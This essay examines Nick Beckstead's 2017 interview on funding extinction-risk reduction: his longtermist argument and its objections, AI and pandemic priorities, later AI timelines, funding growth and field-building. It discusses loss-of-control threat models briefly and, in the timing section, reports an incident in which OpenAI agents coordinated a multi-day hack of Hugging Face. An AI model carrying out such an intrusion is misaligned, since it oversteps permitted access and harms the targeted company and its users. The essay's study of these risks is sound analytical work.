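# Nick Beckstead's 2017 interview on funding extinction-risk reduction, and what followed

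## What did Beckstead argue in 2017, and what was his job?

Nick Beckstead (born 1985) is an American philosopher who has worked as a grantmaker and on AI safety policy. In October 2017, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers with large social benefits, released a long podcast interview with him about how a foundation with billions of dollars should try to prevent human extinction. Robert Wiblin, the organisation's director of research, interviewed him and published the transcript as *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017).

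Beckstead was then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, where his job was to find and recommend grants. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It had between twenty and thirty staff in 2017 and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its grantees included organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how money and careers can do the most good. Some people in the movement also hold longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version of this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) and cite Beckstead's doctoral thesis as a precedent.

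### From philosophy to grantmaking

Beckstead studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota, then philosophy at Rutgers, where he finished his doctorate in 2013. During his doctorate he helped start the first American branch of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, he pledged half of his after-tax income until retirement. His work with Giving What We Can concerned global poverty, even though he was writing about the far future at the time. He told Wiblin that devoting his life to a small chance of doing enormous good had felt "a little bit crazy". After almost two years at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, he joined Open Philanthropy in 2014.

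Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours' umbrella organisation, and Wiblin introduced him as "my boss, in a sense". He and Wiblin agreed on most premises, so the strongest objections to his arguments come from outside the interview.

His job was narrower than the interview's title suggests. He divided most of his time between biology grants and grants to the EA community, including the part of it concerned with extinction. According to the notice for a later talk, *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020*, he had led the creation of the foundation's programmes in both fields. His largest science bets went to three recipients:

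- Target Malaria, which was developing gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) to eliminate malaria.
- Impossible Foods, a maker of plant-based substitutes for meat.
- Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, for better imaging of the brain.

None of these was mainly about extinction risk, and other staff ran the AI grants. When Beckstead put AI at the top of the list, he was defending his employer's ranking, which he agreed with, not describing his own portfolio.

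### The case for the long-term future

The first half hour of the interview condenses his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). The argument there runs as follows:

1. Humanity, or successors of ours whose lives also matter, may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up.)
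3. Some things that people can do now would change the course of that future by more than a trivial amount. An expected improvement of one millionth is enough.
4. Therefore what matters most, for the world as a whole, is doing what is best for that long-run course.

Beckstead uses deliberately low probabilities for the first step. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and he gives humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting that long, arguing that nobody knows enough about the future to justify a lower figure. If humanity does last that long, he gives at least a 1% chance that our descendants will settle other star systems and survive until the final stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years. The expected length of the future is then at least 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years, or 10 billion years.

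Beckstead makes four assumptions to get from the length of the future to its value. He divides history into long periods and assumes that a period containing good lives is better than an empty one, that a period's value does not depend on what happened in other periods, that it does not depend on when the period occurs, and that a gamble is worth its expected value. He supports the second assumption with an example in which world leaders decide to build an asteroid defence, then learn that a vast and happy civilisation existed long before ours. He argues that it would be odd if this news made the defence less worth building.

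On these figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million adds an expected 10,000 years of civilisation, or a hundred centuries. Making the present century go twice as well adds the value of one century. The small cut in risk is therefore a hundred times as valuable, leaving aside the later effects of a better century.

Beckstead wrote, "I don't have great confidence in my thesis." He also found a paradox in his own assumptions. If an outcome could be infinitely good, then any chance of it, however small, beats any certain finite benefit. He had no solution and recommended that people keep using the inconsistent principles "tastefully", which leaves no firm rule for when a probability is too small to act on.

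### Three objections

He discussed three objections to the argument with Wiblin. The one philosophers press most is the person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On this view, if humanity dies out, the happy people who would have lived lose nothing, because they never exist. Beckstead replied that if we prevented a future full of terrible lives, the people who would have lived them would never exist to be grateful, yet few people would call the achievement worthless.

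Defenders usually respond that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding a miserable person makes it worse. Mogensen states this asymmetry in *What does the future ask of us?* Beckstead replies that, leaving aside the interests of people now alive, preventing extinction would then be bad, because some future lives will go badly and count against it, while the good ones count for nothing. A milder version gives possible people some weight, though less than others. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), he tested that version on a choice between protecting toddlers from a disease today and protecting a larger number, not yet born, a few years from now. It is hard to believe that the first programme is better merely because its toddlers already exist.

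The reply is weakest where it appeals to the badness of extinction, since a committed opponent denies that extinction is bad. Beckstead himself argues at length in the thesis that moral intuitions are unreliable and that a few counterexamples are not enough to reject a theory. His defence is that person-affecting views do worse over the whole range of cases, but the thesis leaves out several versions of these views, including one by the philosopher Chris Meacham. He told Wiblin that Meacham's paper was perhaps underrated and that he had thought about it less.

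The second objection is that future welfare counts for less because it is in the future. Economists routinely discount later benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 1% a year, one life now outweighs about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Beckstead accepts discounting for money, which can earn a return in the meantime, but he rejects it for welfare, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later. The injury is the same, but at 5% a year the earlier one counts as more than a hundred times worse.

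Few moral philosophers would dispute that. The weak point is that a steady risk of extinction shrinks the expected future just as a discount rate does, without assuming that later people matter less. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad, a philosopher critical of longtermism, supposes that each century has value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future beyond this century is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20% per century, roughly what some of the most worried authors estimate for this one, that is four centuries' worth of value, compared with the hundred million centuries in Beckstead's sum. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of one century's value.

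The value of the action is large again only if the danger soon passes. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century ever after, the same action is worth about 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the value drops back to a tenth of a century. A constant risk would have to be about one in two million per century to give Beckstead's 1% chance of surviving a billion years. He need not think risk is likely to fall that low, but his estimate implicitly assumes a real chance that it will and that it will stay there.

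Thorstad thinks the usual grounds for such hope, growing wisdom and wealth, are too weak. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would bring the other dangers under control, though Beckstead told Wiblin that very powerful AI, if society succeeded in developing it, would probably solve many other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests a five or ten percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even a much smaller chance would restore most of Beckstead's conclusion. The two sides therefore disagree about a forecast, and neither has much evidence.

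Beckstead's third opponent grants that the future matters but thinks it is too unpredictable for anyone to improve on purpose. Beckstead found this hard to believe, because it implies that nothing useful can be done about nuclear war, asteroids, AI or pandemics. One person may feel powerless, he argued, but thousands of people working on pandemic preparedness could surely detect pandemics earlier and develop vaccines faster.

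That shows that effort can lower a risk, but not that the benefits last or that people can tell beforehand which efforts help. Thorstad questions both in *The scope of longtermism*. Large events often have smaller lasting effects than one would expect. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, for example, had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Where effects do last, our evidence about them is often so poor that the chances of good and of harm largely cancel out. Thorstad accepts that the US programme that tracked about 95% of the large near-Earth asteroids for $70 million is probably an exception. Preventing extinction also avoids part of the worry about lasting benefits, because the rescue needs no lasting effect beyond the species' survival. Telling beforehand which efforts help is harder for AI and engineered pandemics, because there is no comparable record of impacts to calculate from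 and a well-meant project may add to the danger.

### How he chose among risks

Beckstead assessed global catastrophic risks to decide where money should go. These are risks of harm large enough to derail civilisation, including human extinction. For each one, he asked how much harm to expect given its probability and size, how much money and how many very able people were already devoted to it, and how much there was to do about it.

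Open Philanthropy had used this test a few years earlier to rank AI and pandemics first, and Beckstead still mostly agreed with the ranking. He thought both were among the risks most likely to derail civilisation. He also considered both neglected, because he believed Open Philanthropy was the largest foundation funding work on either. His case assumed that transformative AI (AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) and pathogens engineered to be devastating each had some chance of arriving within a couple of decades.

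He was more guarded on the third question, conceding that progress against these risks is harder to judge than progress against malaria or in detecting asteroids. His case rested mainly on the first two answers, though strong answers to those questions were not always enough for him. Meat grown from animal cells promised large benefits and had few funders, but the foundation passed it over because outside scientists doubted that its cost could fall far enough. For AI, there was no such verdict on feasibility, favorable or unfavorable.

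He distinguished two dangers from AI. The first is loss of control, where a very powerful system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. AI alignment is the work of preventing this. The second is that a group with a large lead in AI, possibly one with bad intentions, could use a system it does control to concentrate power in its own hands.

Beckstead thought that the two dangers could interact, and called the combination "a recipe for harm". If alignment is difficult and each company or state fears what a rival would do with a decisive lead, each has a reason to hurry, which leaves less time to make the systems safe. Because a technical solution would not remove that fear and a political agreement would not make a misaligned system safe, he wanted more people to work on AI strategy. This was the 2017 name for work on how companies and states should handle powerful AI, now usually called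 AI governance or policy. He said there was not yet a way of proceeding that the main companies and states could all accept and that would probably deal with both dangers. The EA community had given most of its attention to the technical side.

### Targeted and broad interventions

Preparing for AI is what Beckstead calls a targeted intervention, meaning work against one specific risk. A broad intervention is a general improvement that helps in many scenarios, including unforeseen ones. He gave the example of governments and pundits making precise forecasts and being held accountable for them. Faster economic growth, which he favoured on balance, is another broad intervention.

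In 2013 he had left open whether broad or targeted work was better. The thesis supports caring about the far future, but if good schools and sound institutions are the best way to help it, the practical advice is close to common sense. By 2017 he leaned towards targeted work, and he gave Wiblin two main reasons. First, broad improvements already have many backers, since every company that wants to grow is in some sense working for growth. Second, he had once suspected that people who knew more than he did had a "secret argument" that AI mattered less than it seemed, but after years of debate he had not heard one.

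The first of these is stronger, because silence from sceptics is evidence only if the well-informed ones had reason to join the debate, and many AI researchers at that time had little. Beckstead said that his preference depends on our being able to plan usefully more than five or ten years ahead for technologies that do not yet exist. Anyone who thinks we cannot should favour broad work, but he had come to believe that some of the dangers from such technologies could be anticipated and prepared for.

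### What he did not know

When asked how his own grants had turned out, Beckstead said "we mostly don't know". He had made nearly all of them in the previous year and a half, and scientific research and community growth take time to produce results. He expected to be able to say more in a couple of years.

His other doubt was about how much philanthropists contribute. He liked to read biographies and compilations of great human achievements in science, commerce and politics, and in them "the role of philanthropist seems to be fairly limited". He thought philanthropy had real successes, but more of the credit seemed to go to people who had a new idea or built a new organisation than to those who paid for it. He described this as perhaps his biggest uncertainty about whether he was in the right job.

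## Has the priority he gave to AI risk held up?

AI has advanced faster than Beckstead expected, which strengthens his case for prioritizing AI risk. The evidence on his other criteria is more mixed. Funders spend far more on reducing AI risk than they did in 2017, and nobody has shown how much that spending has reduced it.

### Timing

In 2017 Beckstead told Wiblin that transformative AI within a couple of decades was possible but not his main guess. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker he led and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded, announced the AI Worldview Prize, a competition for arguments that would change its assumptions about AI. The starting odds were Beckstead's own and not necessarily his colleagues'. He gave a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. By AGI he meant programs that could do, for $25 an hour or less, any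 job a person can do, or AI that transformed the world as deeply as such programs would. If AGI arrived by 2070, he gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either die out or lose much of its potential.

He thought computers would eventually do whatever brains do, but he was extremely unsure how much computing power that would take. He expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades and was less confident about later ones. He therefore spread his probability for AGI's arrival over the century, giving each early year about twice as much as each late one. That gives AGI roughly a 5% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 40% chance by 2070. Multiplying the 40% by his 15% gives about a 6% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by 2070.

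The prize was also a way to look for the "secret argument" against worrying about AI that he had waited years to hear. The fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved his odds of AGI by 2043 down to 10% or up to 45%, and $1.5 million for one that moved them below 3% or above 75%. The money gave experts who thought the subject foolish a reason to explain why. FTX went bankrupt in November, before the competition closed, and Beckstead wrote that the fund would very probably never pay. Open Philanthropy later offered $225,000 for essays on similar questions.

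By late 2026 some prominent AI timelines were far shorter than his. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Other forecasters still expected a long wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records.

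These forecasts concern different milestones, and Legg's is the easiest to reach. But the distant dates give little support to the view that Beckstead was too alarmed. His 2022 curve, which is conditional on AGI arriving this century, has its midpoint at around 2055, slightly later than either median.

The recent record also favours people who expected rapid progress. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, worked for years on its global health programmes and was at first sceptical of its AI work. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he admits that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had, though he also warns that extending trends this way can feed a bubble. Beckstead's argument needed only a fair chance that AGI would arrive within a couple of decades, and that chance looks larger now than it did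 in 2017, although a few years of good predictions do not establish when AGI will arrive.

His 15% estimate is much harder to check, because AGI could arrive soon and prove easy to control. Emily Oehlsen, Coefficient Giving's president, refers to an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident makes serious harm from AI agents easier to imagine, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the chance of permanent disaster is 3% or 30%.

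### What Covid-19 showed

Covid-19 tested Beckstead's other priority, pandemic preparedness, within three years of the interview. It killed millions of people and showed that many governments had prepared badly for a danger they had known about for decades. It also supported his view that preparation can work. He had wanted more people to develop faster ways to immunise a population, drugs that act against many viruses, and cheap, widespread diagnosis. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome, helped by years of earlier research on coronaviruses and vaccine technology.

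The Covid-19 pandemic is weaker evidence for his claim that a pandemic could derail civilisation, which was why he put pandemics near the top of his list. The disease killed a small fraction of the people it infected, and essential services kept running. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, an essay on the EA Forum, attributes most of the catastrophic risk to engineered pathogens, because evolution selects diseases for their ability to reproduce and spread, not to kill, whereas a designer could aim for both.

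A country could therefore prepare well for another Covid-19 and still be unready for the danger Beckstead had in mind. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* names two such threats: viruses engineered with AI tools, and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms that immune systems might not recognise because they are built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. The foundation's plan includes protective masks, buildings that limit the spread of disease, and systems that can detect unknown pathogens. These would also help against natural outbreaks, so part of the case for them does not depend on how likely an engineered pandemic is.

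### Is AI risk still neglected?

Beckstead was right that very little money went to AI risk when he and his colleagues chose it. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations working explicitly on risks from superintelligent machines spent $1.75 million in 2014 and $6.6 million in 2016, and loosely forecasts $10.5 million for 2017. These totals leave out mainstream computer science that might also have helped.

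Open Philanthropy changed the scale of funding for work on AI risk. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that it recommended about $40 million of grants on AI risk in 2017, twice what it recommended for either criminal justice reform or farm animal welfare. The total included $30 million for OpenAI. Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, described it in the 2017 talk *Potential risks from advanced AI*.

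The later figures below come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Oehlsen's September 2026 statement for Coefficient Giving. Its AI totals cover technical safety, security and field-building, so they are only roughly comparable with the 2017 total.

| Year | AI risk | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $40 million | about $15 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
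| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by September |

In August 2026 alone, the foundation committed $352 million to its AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, an earlier analysis, had projected the foundation's past giving forward in a straight line and predicted only $105 million for 2025 and $170 million for 2030. As late as March 2026, Berger thought AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

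AI risk is plainly less neglected than it was, which usually means that each further dollar does less good, because funders take the best opportunities first. Coefficient Giving argues that the opportunities have grown as well. Oehlsen writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that staff time is the main limit on what her foundation can achieve. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a member of the foundation's staff, millions of dollars wait another year when the foundation hires one fewer grantmaker. If they are right, Beckstead's claim about neglect now applies more to labour than to money. But these are a funder's judgements about its own field, and a funder that has decided to expand has an incentive to find them persuasive.

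The same criterion now favours biosecurity more than it did in 2017. Beckstead named AI and biosecurity risks together that year, when the foundation gave AI less than three times as much as biosecurity. In 2025 it gave AI more than five times as much. Governments spend heavily on ordinary public health, but much less on pathogens designed to cause a catastrophe.

### What did the money achieve?

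The amount of money committed does not show how much risk has been reduced. A funder can commit several years of support in a day, long before anyone has done the work. Costs can also rise without a matching improvement in results. AI Impacts gives the example of a researcher who moves from a lightly funded non-profit to OpenAI and costs roughly ten times as much there, whether or not the research improves.

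Some spending might even increase the danger. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that for many policy goals, the foundation did not know whether success would be good or bad for society in the long run. For instance, a rule that slows one country's companies might give researchers time to make AI safer or let a less careful rival take the lead. The foundation often declined to pursue such goals and funded research into which goals would help.

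Most of the published assessments come from the funder, Open Philanthropy. Its staff completed an internal review of the AI grants in 2017, and Karnofsky said that it might publish a summary. One public review, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), covers a grant of $1,186,000 towards a competition for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy judged that about ten projects would probably have lost some value without a staff member's help in designing the budgets. This claim is specific and fairly modest, and it doesn't show that the grant made AI safer.

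Other programmes had outcomes to report sooner. In his review of 2017, Karnofsky credited a grantee with a significant part in passing an Illinois law that a state body expected to reduce the prison population by 4,000. He also reported that the 25 largest American grocers had all made animal welfare pledges after campaigns that the foundation's money had probably accelerated. He reported nothing comparable for AI. By 2026 Berger was claiming that the foundation had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". Outsiders can check whether the field has grown, but the purpose of that growth is to make a catastrophe less likely, and nobody can observe how likely one would have been without it.

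Work on AI safety may have become more tractable, and tractability was the weakest part of Beckstead's case. Berger says that by early 2025 more capable models had made safety experiments easier, and that researchers no longer lacked useful ideas but did lack money and talent. In response, his foundation raised its technical safety giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Berger's account is a reason to expect more from recent grants than from those of 2017, though it is too early to know what the recent ones have achieved.

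### Does faster growth make the future safer?

Beckstead argued for targeted work on AI, and he also guessed, more tentatively, that faster economic growth makes the long-run future safer. His reasoning depends on a distinction between two kinds of risk. Some risks accumulate with time, such as the chance of a devastating war in each year that countries keep large nuclear arsenals. Others, which he called step risks, come with a particular advance, such as the first very powerful AI. Faster progress shortens exposure to the risks that accumulate, but it may leave less time to prepare for step risks.

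An invented example shows how the two trade off. Suppose a civilisation faces a 0.2% risk of destruction each year until it passes through one dangerous transition and reaches safety. Its chance of surviving the wait is 0.998^50, or 90.5%, on a fast path that takes 50 years, and 81.9% on a slow path that takes 100. Suppose also that the transition itself carries a 10% risk on the slow path, because people have had longer to prepare. The chance of surviving both the wait and the transition on that path is 0.819 × 0.9, or about 73.7%. The fast path does better only if its transition risk is below about 18.6%, since 0.905 × (1 − 0.186) is also about 73.7%.

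A fast transition can therefore be almost twice as dangerous as a slow one without raising the overall risk. But this assumes a yearly risk of 0.2%. At 0.02%, the fast path loses its advantage once its transition risk passes about 10.9%, which leaves hardly any room for worse preparation.

Beckstead thought that growth might lower the step risks too. He was sympathetic to *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, in which the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that growing societies tend to become more tolerant and fair. People who expect to get richer may see less reason to fight over how wealth is divided, which would make it easier to compromise and avoid war. GiveWell, the charity evaluator where Open Philanthropy began, had written in an earlier post, *Empowerment and catastrophic risk*, that economic and technological progress clearly reduces some natural risks, including asteroids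 and non-engineered pandemics.

Wiblin objected that general improvements in productivity also help people who do harm, intentionally or not, and he suspected that such harm might make up a large share of human activity. Life had improved since 1800, he said, but nobody in the nineteenth century had the means to drive humanity extinct. Beckstead accepted that past gains in welfare do not settle how growth affects the very long run, which he called "inherently a speculative question". His preference for growth was a guess about which considerations weigh more, with no firmer support in the interview.

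As Beckstead and Wiblin describe his book *Stubborn Attachments*, the economist Tyler Cowen cares about the distant future for much the same reasons as they do, but concludes that society should maximise the sustainable rate of economic growth. Beckstead expected progress to follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. On that view, a civilisation that grows faster reaches the plateau sooner but is no richer millions of years later, so whether it reaches a good plateau at all matters far more. If "sustainable" includes not destroying ourselves, the two positions are close. Cowen did not take part in the interview, but Beckstead guessed that they would still disagree about whether anyone can usefully prepare for specific risks.

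### Growth and the speed of AI

General growth and the speed of AI development are separate questions. Better housing policy or cheaper energy can make people richer without bringing AGI much closer, whereas faster AI research brings forward a step Beckstead considered among the most dangerous. He told Wiblin that the case for speed was less clear if AI might arrive within a couple of decades, because society would be less prepared. Coefficient Giving can therefore support both growth and AI safety without contradiction, as it has since launching two growth funds in 2025. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen go further and describe safety as a form of progress that can speed up other kinds.

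Beckstead had tried to calculate the effect of faster AI in GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015). He used a survey from a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk, whose median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. He spread the other 14 points evenly over 85 years, or about 0.16 points a year, and assumed that safe AI would end those risks, so getting it a year sooner would avoid 0.16 points. For illustration, he supposed that 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, so each year of research lost would add 0.125 points. On those figures, faster AI would slightly reduce the total risk, but he had little confidence in the survey and called the overall effect unclear.

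The odds he gave in 2022 reverse the result. A 60% chance of AGI this century and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it comes give a risk of 9%. If 20 years of research would halve that, each year of research lost adds about 0.23 percentage points of risk and removes only 0.16. The comparison is rough, because his 15% includes disasters short of extinction and he gave it only for AGI developed by 2070. Still, anyone who shares his later view of AI risk needs a better argument for hurrying than his model provides.

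In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause but proposed legislation that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

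Delays of that length add little risk in Beckstead's framework. If the yearly risk from sources other than AI is 0.2%, waiting 90 days adds about 0.05 percentage points, and ten such waits add about half a point. The delays are worthwhile if they reduce the risk from the AI transition by more than they add.

Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet, but that would not make the plan wrong about the danger. A harder problem is that a delay can make the transition riskier if only the more careful developers observe it. Beckstead's 2015 model left out which country or organisation gets advanced AI first, which he listed as a limitation. The case for waiting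 is therefore much stronger if the leading companies and states all wait, and in 2017 he wanted more people to work on how to get them to agree.

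## Did field-building produce the people he asked for?

There are now many of the specialists Beckstead asked for in 2017. About 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, and the man he named as a model for government careers went on to work at the White House. Surveys suggest that field-building (spending to increase the number and skill of people working on a problem) brought in many of the newcomers, though the main funder ran those surveys. Some of the newcomers now work for the companies racing to build powerful AI.

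### What he asked for

Beckstead mainly asked people to pick one piece of a problem, work on it full time and become expert in it. He told Wiblin that, judging from the biographies he had read, it is "really hard to have a home run as a spare time venture". He also thought the EA community put too much emphasis on earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate). Open Philanthropy already had money for AI strategy but was struggling to find people to do the work.

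He preferred a small, committed community to a mass movement, at least for the time being. A mass movement needs a standard job that thousands of people can do. Teach for America, which trains graduates to teach in American schools, had one, but the EA community had nothing similar to offer except donating. He doubted that AI strategy needed 2,000 people. He wanted good managers and operations staff as well as researchers, because organisations need all three.

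He suggested several routes:

- For technical AI safety, a residency at Google Brain, then Google's main deep learning group, which he thought quicker than a doctorate. A doctorate in machine learning or work at a laboratory that Open Philanthropy funded would also do.
- For AI strategy, no particular degree. He advised people to try some of the open questions 80,000 Hours had listed and to talk to Luke Muehlhauser, who was looking for recruits at Open Philanthropy.
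- For government, a job in Washington relevant to AI. His "archetype of success" was Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies.
- For biosecurity, a doctorate in a field such as immunology or vaccine development, or a fellowship at a policy centre.

Beckstead's advice was least detailed on government. He admitted that he did not know which offices mattered most and said somebody needed to work that out.

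### How many people came

By one count, AI safety organisations had about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical research staff doubled from 300 to 600. Staff working on governance, policy and advocacy rose from 100 to 500, which is the shift Beckstead wanted.

These figures are rough. The analyst who compiled them listed about 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations, looked at their websites, staff profiles and publications, and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. This method misses academics who study AI safety outside organisations with that label, and readers pointed out that several Chinese groups were absent. A researcher at one Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical staff, while the analyst had estimated 10.

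Other errors inflate the figures. The count includes 25 safety workers at a Cambridge institute, although a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The 2025 list is also more complete than the 2022 one, so some of the apparent growth is people who were already in the field in 2022. The field has clearly grown, but "nearly tripled in three years" is probably too strong.

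The field has also grown more slowly than the AI industry. The same data imply that technical safety staff increased by about 21% a year, while OpenAI alone grew from roughly 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025.

### What did the funding cause?

By mid-2025, Open Philanthropy's field-building programme had made more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million, according to its *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* page. If that money had produced all 1,100 AI safety workers and nothing else, each would have cost about $450,000. The true cost could be well above or below that, because the programme also recruits for other fields and some of the 1,100 would have entered AI safety without it.

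To find out, the foundation surveyed people in longtermist work whose careers looked especially promising. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who had worked with Beckstead on biology grants, ran the survey in late 2020. They invited 242 people and got 217 replies, an unusually high rate for a questionnaire that took two or three hours. Most of the influences respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018, when Beckstead was making grants to the EA community.

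Rose and Zabel asked respondents what had most increased the good they expected to do. Among 34 named influences, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writing 20–30%, and local groups and discussion sites 10–20%. On a separate question that let respondents credit individuals they had talked to, about 30% went to those individuals. University groups received most of the credit given to groups, and about half of it went to those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard.

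That pattern fits Beckstead's preference for a small community, where personal contact is easier. It also surprised the people running the survey. They had thought a few projects might have had more than a hundred times the effect of the rest, but the credit was spread much more evenly.

The foundation ran a similar survey in 2023, and a member of its staff describes the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Respondents listed their four most important influences without prompting, and 60% included a programme or organisation that the field-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

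The 60% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the funder and its advisers chose whom to survey. They chose people they knew or had heard of, and the foundation was more likely to know people who had attended a programme it paid for. In 2020 some of the advisers worked at organisations listed on the questionnaire. The survey also consists mainly of success stories, as Rose acknowledges, since someone whom a university group had put off the subject would not have been invited.

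An influence can also be important to someone without having changed where they ended up. Marius Hobbhahn's career is close to the one Beckstead recommended. Someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, during his first week at university in 2015. He took a master's degree in machine learning and began a doctorate, received a grant for safety research in 2022, and joined MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, in 2023. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. One could credit the book, the grant and MATS for his career, but he was already preparing for safety work years before the grant and MATS.

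For some people, the programmes mainly saved time. One contributor to *The case for AI safety capacity building work* credits a grant and a fellowship with starting his career sooner, but adds, "I probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless." When MATS asked one winter's participants what they would otherwise have done, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research anyway and 21% said they might have worked at a technology company on something else. Participants could choose more than one answer, and people are not very good at predicting what they would have done, but this is still a better question than what influenced them.

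Together, the surveys are strong evidence that field-building had some effect. Several hundred people, many of them now in responsible jobs, independently named the same few programmes. We still don't know how many of them would be doing something else today without those programmes. We would learn more from comparing applicants who narrowly won places with those who narrowly missed out than from another survey of successful people.

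### The government route

Matheny's later career made him an even better model than he was in 2017. In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and in 2022 he became president of RAND, one of the largest American policy research institutes.

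CSET is also the clearest example of funding reaching policy through both research and careers. Its researchers studied how the United States and its allies could restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, and several of them joined the Biden administration, which in October 2022 imposed broad controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them. CSET was not solely responsible, since many officials wanted the controls for military reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. People also dispute whether the controls reduce the danger, since they may slow China down but may also make an agreement with it harder to reach.

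Muehlhauser, who later led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, makes a broader claim. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credits export controls, government AI safety institutes and the draft European code of practice for AI largely to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He considers public argument a small part of the work. His own grants had helped to build the field he was judging, but his claim matches Beckstead's request for experts in useful jobs rather than a popular campaign.

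People who later discover behind-the-scenes influence may also resent it. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that the fellows drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and towards speculative disasters. They also said the rules the fellows favoured might protect the leading AI companies from competition. Horizon says it does not direct its fellows' policy work, but a fellowship can still influence policy if it mostly selects people who already share a concern.

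The influence has proved easy to reverse. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 his administration was attacking effective altruism by name for promoting AI "doom". Critics of the administration call this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. Even so, a young person who copied Matheny's career today might be turned down for jobs because of connections that would once have helped.

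### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Beckstead did not mention OpenAI in the interview, although his employer had announced its largest AI grant, to that organization, seven months earlier. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit, paid over three years with no restriction on its use. In return, Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with one other member for overseeing its safety and governance work.

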